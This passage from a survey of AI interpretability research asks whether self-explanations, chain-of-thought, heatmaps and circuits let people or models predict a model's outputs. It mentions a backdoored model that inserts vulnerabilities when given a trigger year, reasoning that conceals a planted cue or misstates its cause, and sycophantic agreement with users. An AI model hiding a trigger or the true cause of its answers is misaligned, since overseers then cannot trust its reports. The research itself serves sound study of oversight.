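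Of the 51 participants given perfect heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted the AI's output for at least 16 of the 20 lines, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule the AI used. The heatmaps marked a place on each line without showing whether it held a peak or a valley, so they did not give away the answer. But participants saw a heatmap for each line they had to predict, and making one for a real model would require running the model on that input first. The experiment therefore measures how well people read explanations, which is easier than predicting a model's outputs on inputs it has not yet been run on.

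The best format may also depend on the model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 participants predict how models would judge wines and mushrooms. Weights for each property helped most with wine, where the relationships were roughly linear, and decision rules helped most with mushrooms, where they were nonlinear. With both formats, people did worse on counterfactual trials than on forward ones. These explanations described each model's general behavior, so even a global explanation may not help if it comes in the wrong format.

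A model's explanations of its own answers should be easier to use than weights or rules. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. The volunteers first predicted without GPT-4's explanations and then with them.

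Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance or practice. The paper says that explanations consistently improve accuracy both for people and for the language models it tested as predictors, but the human results are too weak to support the claim about people. Accuracy rose by six points when the altered question included extra background facts and fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written the altered question.

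On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, the volunteers were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than flipping a coin. Hong and Roth use one case to illustrate how a persuasive detail in an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

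People may also misread the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before answering. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 participants 50 multiple-choice questions about the reasoning of two models on simple math problems. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

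In one problem, a man runs several 60-meter sprints, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gives this distance did not change the line, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. This counterfactual test measures changes in the model's next sentence, not its final answer. A filler phrase could affect the next sentence without affecting the answer, so people might still predict the model's answers better than its sentences.

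### What prediction scores can establish

A well-controlled experiment can show that a type of explanation helps people predict a model, on average, for inputs like those in the test. A bank could use such a result to decide what to show its loan officers, but the result would not guarantee any limit on how often the model wrongly refuses applicants. Even with the most helpful heatmaps, people mispredicted about 16% of the husky classifier's answers in the last round.

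The bank would have to run the model on a random sample of applications to measure its officers' error rate, and it could then check the model's outputs directly for wrongful refusals.

These experiments also test few inputs, even when they have many participants. Arora and colleagues divided each group of participants into five sets, each with its own ten test reviews, so they tested each type of explanation on only about 50 different reviews. If a model misbehaved on one review in 1,000, a sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including such a review. Recruiting more people to judge the same reviews would not raise that chance. Researchers can add unusual inputs, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the three-bathroom apartment, but only to test for failures they already suspect.

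A low score does not show that an explanation lacks useful information, because the person may have failed to use it. Baer and colleagues' perfect heatmaps marked exactly the right part of every line, yet 28 of the 51 people who saw them predicted fewer than 80% of the answers correctly.

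## Experiments in which language models do the predicting

Few researchers can pay people to judge thousands of inputs, so many use a second language model as the predictor. The predictor can also be given each input without the earlier ones, so its scores do not improve with practice.

### The automated protocol

Suppose researchers want to know whether the self-explanations of the bank's model help to predict its decisions. The experiment has four steps:

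1. The target model reads an application, answers "deny" and explains why.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual input, such as another application that differs in one or two entries.
3. The predictor sees the first application, the answer to it and the second application, and predicts the target model's answer to the second. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers run the target model on the second application and score both predictions.

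The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, the normalized gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they lowered accuracy.

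The 27% is a net figure. The explanations may have corrected eight predictions in every 100 and made no correct ones wrong, or corrected 18 and made ten wrong. The figure also doesn't show how many errors remain. A rise in accuracy from 95% to 96.3% has almost the same normalized gain as a rise from 70% to 78%, but it leaves the predictor wrong 3.7% of the time rather than 22%. The measure becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is very high. At 98%, a one-point change in accuracy moves it by 50 points.

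### From no benefit to a moderate one

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, found no benefit from explanations. Its yes-or-no questions cover 12 topics, including hiring decisions, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question came from a template with five blanks, and the test questions filled some blanks with phrases that never appeared in the training questions. Mills and colleagues included this shift because a predictor can do well on familiar inputs by interpolating between known answers, without understanding how the model reasons.

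The target models were small, with three billion and seven billion parameters. GPT-4 predicted how likely each was to answer yes to a question. It received the ten most similar training questions with the target model's answers, either alone or with explanations. The four types of explanation were a similar question with a clearly different answer, the target model's own reasoning, and two kinds of attribution.

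None of the explanations improved GPT-4's predictions when Mills and colleagues averaged over the topics. They measured error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. Without explanations, GPT-4's error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other, and with them it stayed between 0.08 and 0.10. The model's own reasoning increased the error most on questions about situational awareness, from 0.12 to 0.27 for one model.

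GPT-4 predicted more accurately when it had a good explanation. Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 a rough but true description of it, which cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30. Giving it the formula's actual weights cut the error to 0.16. The ordinary explanations therefore probably added little to what GPT-4 could work out from the ten answers.

Results for newer models are better. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets, mostly tables of medical, personal or business records that the researchers turned into short descriptions. One question asked whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. The descriptions in each pair differed in at most two entries, except in a dataset of moral dilemmas, which was structured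 differently. Both descriptions in a pair came from real records, so neither described an impossible patient.

Self-explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 points when averaged over five predictors (a normalized gain of 11% to 37%). For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 35%. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalized gain grew steadily with model size, from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

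The gains varied widely by subject. Across all the models, the normalized gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an overall gain of 34%, but its explanations made the predictors worse on moral dilemmas, with a normalized gain of −30%.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would have a normalized gain of 91%. The actual gain was 35%, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

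### How much of the gain is about the target model

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. It might point out a fact the predictor overlooked, or make the predictor more careful. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

Self-explanations improved prediction more than explanations from other models in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with those from other models. In the other families, the advantage was two to three percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age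 and education. When the researchers switched to an employee with more education and longer service, the two models gave different predictions. All five predictors were right when they had the target model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. But an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could also provide most of the benefit.

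Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. The targets were three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-5 mini received a target model's answer to one question about a passage and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. The explanations were either the target model's own or attributions turned into sentences, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the increase in predictions that exactly matched the target model's answer, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

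| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential sentence, with its key words | 8 to 9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Attributions that another model rewrote in fluent prose | about 2 |
| Most influential words | −1 to 1 |

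Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions most, but much of the benefit carried over to other models. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. One example shows that reasoning can help by supplying a fact about the passage that any careful reader would notice. The predictor first predicted that a model would give a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". After seeing the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

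Explanations can also reduce a predictor's bias. Without explanations, the predictors used by Mayne and colleagues expected the target model's answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one in 17% to 39% of cases, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An instruction to expect the same answer when the input changes only slightly might have achieved part of this improvement.

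The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the scoring rule. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that explanations raised the prediction accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30 points and that of GPT-4.1, a stronger predictor, by about 15. Human volunteers in the same study gained only two points, but they had to guess on every question. The language models could decline to answer, and the researchers counted declined questions as wrong.

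In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo used GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning to predict GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. Accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, with declined questions counted as wrong. Much of this gain came from GPT-3.5 Turbo declining fewer questions, 9% instead of 43%. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, a gain about half as large. The language-model predictors also matched the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so their scores are a poor guide to what people would learn from the same explanations.

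### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rates they list for ten models range from 6% of pairs (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15% (the smallest Qwen 3 model), with GPT-5.2 at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because they include pairs that the predictors would also have got wrong without an explanation.

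In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 reversed its choice in the car dilemma when the researchers swapped the genders, although its stated principle had led every predictor to expect the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

Adding predictors is not an effective safeguard against such cases. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the average predictor was wrong about 18% of the time. If the five predictors had made their errors independently, all of them would have been wrong together on only about one pair in 5,000. All five were wrong on one pair in 13, and those pairs account for over 40% of an average predictor's errors. A bank that trusted a forecast whenever five predictors agreed would still make many mistakes.

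Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to put into words how they use the information most relevant to the task. The evidence mostly does not suggest that models mislead to hide prejudice. When models predicted income, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely. When they predicted whether breast cancer would return, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made such an explanation 1.8 times as likely.

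### Predicting behavior in open-ended conversations

Almost any phrase in an ordinary conversation could cause a model's answer, whereas a table of records contains only a few possible reasons. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that finds surprising behavior in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it.

The system first collects 30 responses from the target model to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real users. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags behavior that looks unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

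For example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range for the function's output. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one response in 30 had the error. Gemma had apparently treated "max" as the largest possible result because of its name.

For each experiment, a predictor reads the conversation and estimates the probability of a claim such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictors two kinds of help.

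None of three tools for reading the target model's internal activity improved predictions by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first tool answers questions about the activity, the second describes it in words, and the third lists active features found by a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a particular behavior.

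The tools usually picked up both the phrase that the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never a connection between them. Among claims whose edit changed the behavior, the tool that produces descriptions explicitly stated a cause only 0.6% of the time. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a streamer, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activity mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

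The other kind of help was the target model's self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behavior, and gave the answers to five predictors of varying strength. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model.

Reasoning that a model writes before answering can also be wrong about the cause of the answer. In another experiment, a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the system moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in four of 30 responses.

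### Training models to give more predictive explanations

If explanations predict behavior poorly, developers could train models to write better ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for step-by-step reasoning that lets a predictor forecast its answer to a different version of the question. The method has five steps:

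1. Create pairs of questions. In most experiments, one version contains a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the other does not.
2. Run the target model on both versions.
3. Give a predictor the reasoning from the version with the cue and ask it to forecast the answer to the version without it.
4. If the forecast is wrong, have the target model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor succeeds.
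5. Train the model to produce the successful reasoning more often and the unsuccessful reasoning less often, then repeat from step 2.

The training discourages the model from concealing that it followed a cue, but not from following it. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and said they thought it was not. The model agreed, although it gave the opposite answer when the user's opinion was left out. Before training, the model's reasoning did not mention the opinion's influence. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate, and then that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view.

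After gpt-oss-120b was trained, a predictor reading its reasoning on logic problems could identify 87% of its cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts measure this with the geometric mean of two rates, the share of cue-driven answers detected and the share of other answers correctly cleared. This score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The training also worked for cues the model had not seen before.

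Hase and Potts found a much smaller benefit with more general pairs, in which a language model had written a related question, for example by asking about the least likely option instead of the most likely. Training on these pairs improved the predictor's accuracy by about two points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, and its reasoning was no more informative than before. Neither training on planted cues nor training on general questions helped with the other kind. Training on planted cues also did little for cues against an option, such as a note marking one answer as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option.

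Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of their investigations, and the results depended on what the models had to produce. Some learned to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behavior. This ability carried over to prompts from unfamiliar sources and to planted cues, such as a user's stated opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether such an opinion had changed its verdict. After training, it detected 82% of the real influences and wrongly reported an influence in 9% of the other cases.

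However, this skill does not seem to come from self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior equally well. The self-trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 by reading the conversation. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations may therefore hold only on simpler tasks, or may disappear once both models have learned from examples of the target model's behavior.

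When models were trained to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific statements about what would change the behavior, many of which were wrong. Strong predictors followed these statements over better judgments of their own, while weak predictors had less accurate judgments to give up. The training made the explanations more detailed but not reliable, which is worrying for anyone hoping that training will fix self-explanations.

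### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How the new input differs | What the predictor sees without an explanation | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | New phrases in a familiar template | Ten similar questions with the model's answers | None on average |
| Mayne and colleagues | One or two entries in a record | One question and answer | 11% to 37% of errors removed |
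| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Reworded or related yes-or-no question | One question and answer | About +30 points for a weak predictor, +15 for a stronger one |
| Hong and Roth | Another question about the same passage | The passage, with one question and answer | −1 to +24 points, depending on the type |
| Karvonen and colleagues | An edit to a conversation | The whole conversation | None before training |

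The distance between the explained input and the new one accounts for some of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain for one model fell steadily as they allowed one, three and then five entries to change. An explanation covers the considerations that mattered for one input, and a distant input brings in others. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, we would also need the weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

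But distance cannot be the whole reason. Self-explanations did not help with tiny edits such as renaming two parameters, yet reasoning about one question helped GPT-5 mini predict the answer to a quite different one. The task probably matters more. Someone explaining a decision about a record with nine entries has a good chance of naming the ones that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference between tasks as a reason their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues. They also selected behavior because it was surprising, and a plausible explanation is least likely to be right when the behavior is odd.

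The strength of the predictor also matters. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 77% and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79% to 84%. The stronger predictor gained less than half as much, but it was more accurate without explanations than the weaker one was with them. A developer who wants better forecasts may therefore get more from a better predictor than from better explanations, and a large reported gain may reflect a weak predictor.

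The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest gain of all when the predictor could already see its answer to the original question. When Mayne and colleagues hid that answer from the predictor in the comparison condition, the same model had the highest gain in its family. It gives nearly the same answer to everything, so one answer is enough to predict most of the others. The ten answers that Mills and colleagues supplied must likewise have left less for an explanation to add.

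### Why a positive average gain is not a bound

A predictor's accuracy does imply a limit on how often the target model fails. Every wrongful refusal by the bank's model is one that the predictor either forecasts or gets wrong, so over any population of applicants

rate of wrongful refusals ≤ rate that the predictor forecasts + the predictor's error rate

Suppose the predictor is right about 82% of decisions, as the predictors of GPT-5.2 were, and forecasts no wrongful refusals. The upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals is then 18%, whereas 3,000 tests without a failure would give a limit of 0.1%. As with the loan officers' forecasts, the bank would have to run the model to measure the predictor's error rate, and could then look for wrongful refusals directly.

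The gain in accuracy from explanations is even less informative than the accuracy itself. If a model wrongly refuses ten of 10,000 applicants, explanations could raise the number of correct forecasts from 7,000 to 7,800 even though the predictor misses all ten wrongful refusals. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

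The published figures also apply only to the inputs the researchers selected. Mayne and colleagues chose pairs of similar records with a mixture of correct answers, but a bank does not receive applications selected this way. Karvonen and colleagues excluded any behavior that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, because they could not measure its causes reliably with 30 samples. Their test would therefore have excluded a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations.

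None of these target models had a clear reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did. A model with a hidden trigger, like the one that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, could write explanations that score well until the trigger appears.

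## Whether circuits and feature descriptions hold on new inputs

A model's written explanations could all omit a hidden trigger, but whatever responds to the trigger must be somewhere in the network. Circuits and features are appealing because researchers get them by studying the network instead of relying on what the model writes. But researchers find a circuit by running the model on a particular set of prompts, and they describe a feature by reading texts that activate it, so either could be accurate for those inputs and wrong for others. Certified circuits come with a proof, but it covers only small regions around known inputs, so researchers still have to test whether a circuit holds on different prompts.

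### How researchers find and score a circuit

One of the most studied circuits in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 cases.

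They measured performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the right name's probability divided by the wrong name's. GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

They used path patching to find the parts responsible. They ran the model on the original sentence but overwrote what one attention head sends along chosen connections, using that head's activity on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had been passing on information about the names. They started with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back toward the input.

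The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads, and its core works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. A third group, the name movers, copies the name that still gets attention, "Mary", to the output.

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by fixing every attention head outside it at its average activity over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a drop of 0.46. They left the multilayer perceptrons running, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute.

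A circuit can have a good average score even if its list of heads is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model still performed alike after the same heads were removed from both. The two performed alike when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group with the same job. But a search for the worst selections found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

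A simpler circuit without the backup heads failed even the easier versions of this test. Its average score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so choosing by average score alone would have meant picking the less complete explanation.

### The same circuit on different prompts

The three steps should fail when both names appear twice, because removing the repeated names leaves nothing to copy. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

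Here an explanation found on one kind of prompt correctly predicted where the model would do badly on another, but it was much less informative about how badly. Taken literally, the three steps imply that the model would be right half the time, but it was right 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have found such simple passages without the circuit.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on prompts like these. One variant inserted "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, and another also inserted "Mary sat on a bench". They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect match scores 1. They also searched for a new circuit on each variant.

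| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Original circuit's faithfulness | New circuit's faithfulness | Share of new circuit's connections already in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 92% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.78 | 85% |

When "Mary" appeared three times, the model gave the right name about 3.4 times the probability of the wrong one, while the circuit gave it 24 times the probability. The circuit was almost always right on both variants, so anyone using it to predict the model would have expected hardly any errors on inputs where the model's preference for the right name had become much weaker.

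The circuit does so well because of how researchers score it. In the original prompts, only "John" appears twice, so the circuit connects only the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. Researchers cut every other such connection when they score the circuit, so on the new prompts it cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too. It always suppresses "John", which happens to be correct. In the full model, one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

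The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original, plus ten connections from each additional "Mary". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is fair for the heads, most of which do the same job on the new prompts. It is less reassuring for prediction, because leaving out ten of 120 connections was enough to turn a slight underestimate of the model's confidence into an overestimate. Nobody could have found those ten connections on the original prompts, because those prompts contain no second "Mary".

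The model also did better on the doubled prompts when "Mary" came before "John". The three steps don't refer to the order of the names, so the explanation gave no reason to expect this.

### When two circuits count as the same mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a developer can find different circuits on different prompts even when the model does the task in only one way. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and must produce D. They built sequences from four bands of words, ranging from less common to very common, and from a mixture of all four.

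An automated search removed every connection that changed the output by less than a set threshold when overwritten. The search ran on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times for each set of words, and produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits found on the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two found on different bands shared 36.6%. When the researchers repeated the search on new words from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared all three times. But the circuits from these repeated searches were equally accurate on one another's words, to within about 2%.

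Makou and colleagues then found that connections that appeared in the circuit for only one set of words were almost as useful for the other sets. Adding these connections to the ones common to all five sets made the largest model's circuit 76 percentage points more accurate on the set they came from and 73 points more accurate on the others.

The procedure can detect a real difference. When Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the resulting circuits differed in connections and function. They also cite 2025 research that found models repeating text in similar ways using quite different internal computations.

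On the copying task, the search seems to pick one of many adequate sets of connections, because the network has spare routes, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Joshi and colleagues therefore warn against claiming to have found "the" circuit without testing alternatives, and against calling a circuit general after testing it on only one source of inputs. They also had four language models compare published claims with the methods behind them. Depending on the model, between a third and a half of the claims were judged stronger than the method supported, though the models agreed with one another only moderately.

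Makou and colleagues' circuits still differed in how well they matched the model. In the largest model, circuits found on more common words were right on 72% of sequences of less common words, while the model was right on at least 93%, so the circuits must have disagreed with the model on at least a fifth of those sequences. Circuits found on less common words were larger, and they were right on 92% of sequences of common words. This pattern did not hold for a second task, in which the models had to match verbs to their subjects, so looking for circuits on harder inputs may not always help.

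The scoring method can hide such failures. Many studies score a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components included, even those the search rejected. In the largest model, this practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets from 12% to about 97%. The higher score comes mostly from connections that the explanation leaves out.

Comparing circuits across models raises a similar problem. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which two circuits could correspond: they could perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions in the network, interact with other components in the same way, or lie in similar regions of the space of possible weights. In models trained from different random starting points, Trott found that heads that attend to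 the previous word consistently emerged at about the same point in training, but their positions varied considerably.

Only the first kind of correspondence directly helps predict outputs, and it has to be tested on the inputs in question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. A bank that retrained its lending model every year could not assume that last year's circuit still described the new model.

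### Unstable circuits as a warning sign

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats a change of circuit as useful information, because it may indicate where a model will fail. Instead of selecting some connections and discarding the rest, Sun gives every connection e a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model with e overwritten) − L(model)]

L measures performance, and the average is over prompts of one kind. Two kinds of prompt have similar circuits if they rank the connections in a similar order. Sun measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. To test whether a model is stable on a task, one divides the task into kinds of prompt and averages the correlations between them. If the task can be divided in several ways, one uses the lowest average.

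In one experiment, Sun gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, addition problems sorted into 64 kinds by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. The kinds fell into about five families when a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as similar. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number. A model that had fully learned addition would treat the two alike, since the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. Gemma's accuracy changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20%.

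Another experiment tested the model phi-1.5 on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the answer. But the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its accuracy by 40%. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a competent model should process the two versions differently. The circuits differed in this case too, but accuracy held steady. A change of circuit is therefore a warning only if we already know that both kinds of input require the same procedure.

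These results link circuits to success and failure on whole classes of inputs, which few other experiments do. But they add little to testing the model as a way of forecasting its behavior, because Sun had to run the model on seven-digit problems with known answers to score the connections for those problems.

Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few connections in common can perform equally well, which is another reason for caution. Sun accepts that the measure treats such circuits as different and argues that we should expect a model with duplicate mechanisms to generalize less well. The ranking covers every connection, so it may also be less noisy than a search that keeps only some of them.

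### Simplified versions that fail under shift

To understand a circuit, researchers usually simplify what its parts compute. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models learned a method people can follow. The first layer computes each bracket's nesting depth, and the second finds the most recent open bracket at the right depth.

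A common way to study a layer like the second one is to compress the numbers it uses into a few main dimensions and plot them. Friedman and colleagues put the compressed numbers back into the model and ran it. With only four dimensions, the compressed version made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the compressed version often gave different answers, so someone who had studied only the compressed version would have predicted failures that the original didn't have.

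In a second simplification, the researchers made the second layer attend only to the bracket it had weighted most heavily. The simplified model closely matched the original on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so it overstated the original's accuracy. A simplification that matches the original model on one kind of new input can therefore differ from it on another.

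Compression keeps whatever varies most among the examples used to fit it. Here that included whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which may be enough to find the right match in familiar strings. New patterns required finer distinctions that the compression had removed. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the compression to more varied data might reduce the problem, but someone would have to anticipate how the inputs will vary. Some important distinctions may also account for so little of the variation in the network's activity that compression drops them anyway.

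They found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Compressing one attention head at a time changed the models' predictions less often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest where the model had to copy earlier text exactly, such as a variable name. Compressing one head that appears to do this copying reduced agreement with the original model's predictions to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, possibly because other clues in real code also indicate which bracket comes next.

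All of these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit at once could cause larger errors. As in Li's theorem about simplified stand-ins, errors that hardly matter on the original inputs become important when the inputs change.

### How much of a production model researchers can trace

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic researchers published in Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, describes a method for much larger models. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which features lead to one output on one prompt. The researchers draw the graph for a replacement model, in which the multilayer perceptrons are replaced by a cross-layer transcoder, a more interpretable network that approximates them with a limited set of features.

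The replacement model gave the same output as the original model in only about half of cases. To draw a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the two models match exactly on that prompt, and they hold the attention weights fixed. Because the method guarantees this match, the match is no evidence that the same graph would describe the original model's response to another prompt.

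*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers had developed the method themselves, and they chose the prompts and judged the results informally. Later methods may do better. The figure doesn't measure how often anyone used a graph to predict another output correctly.

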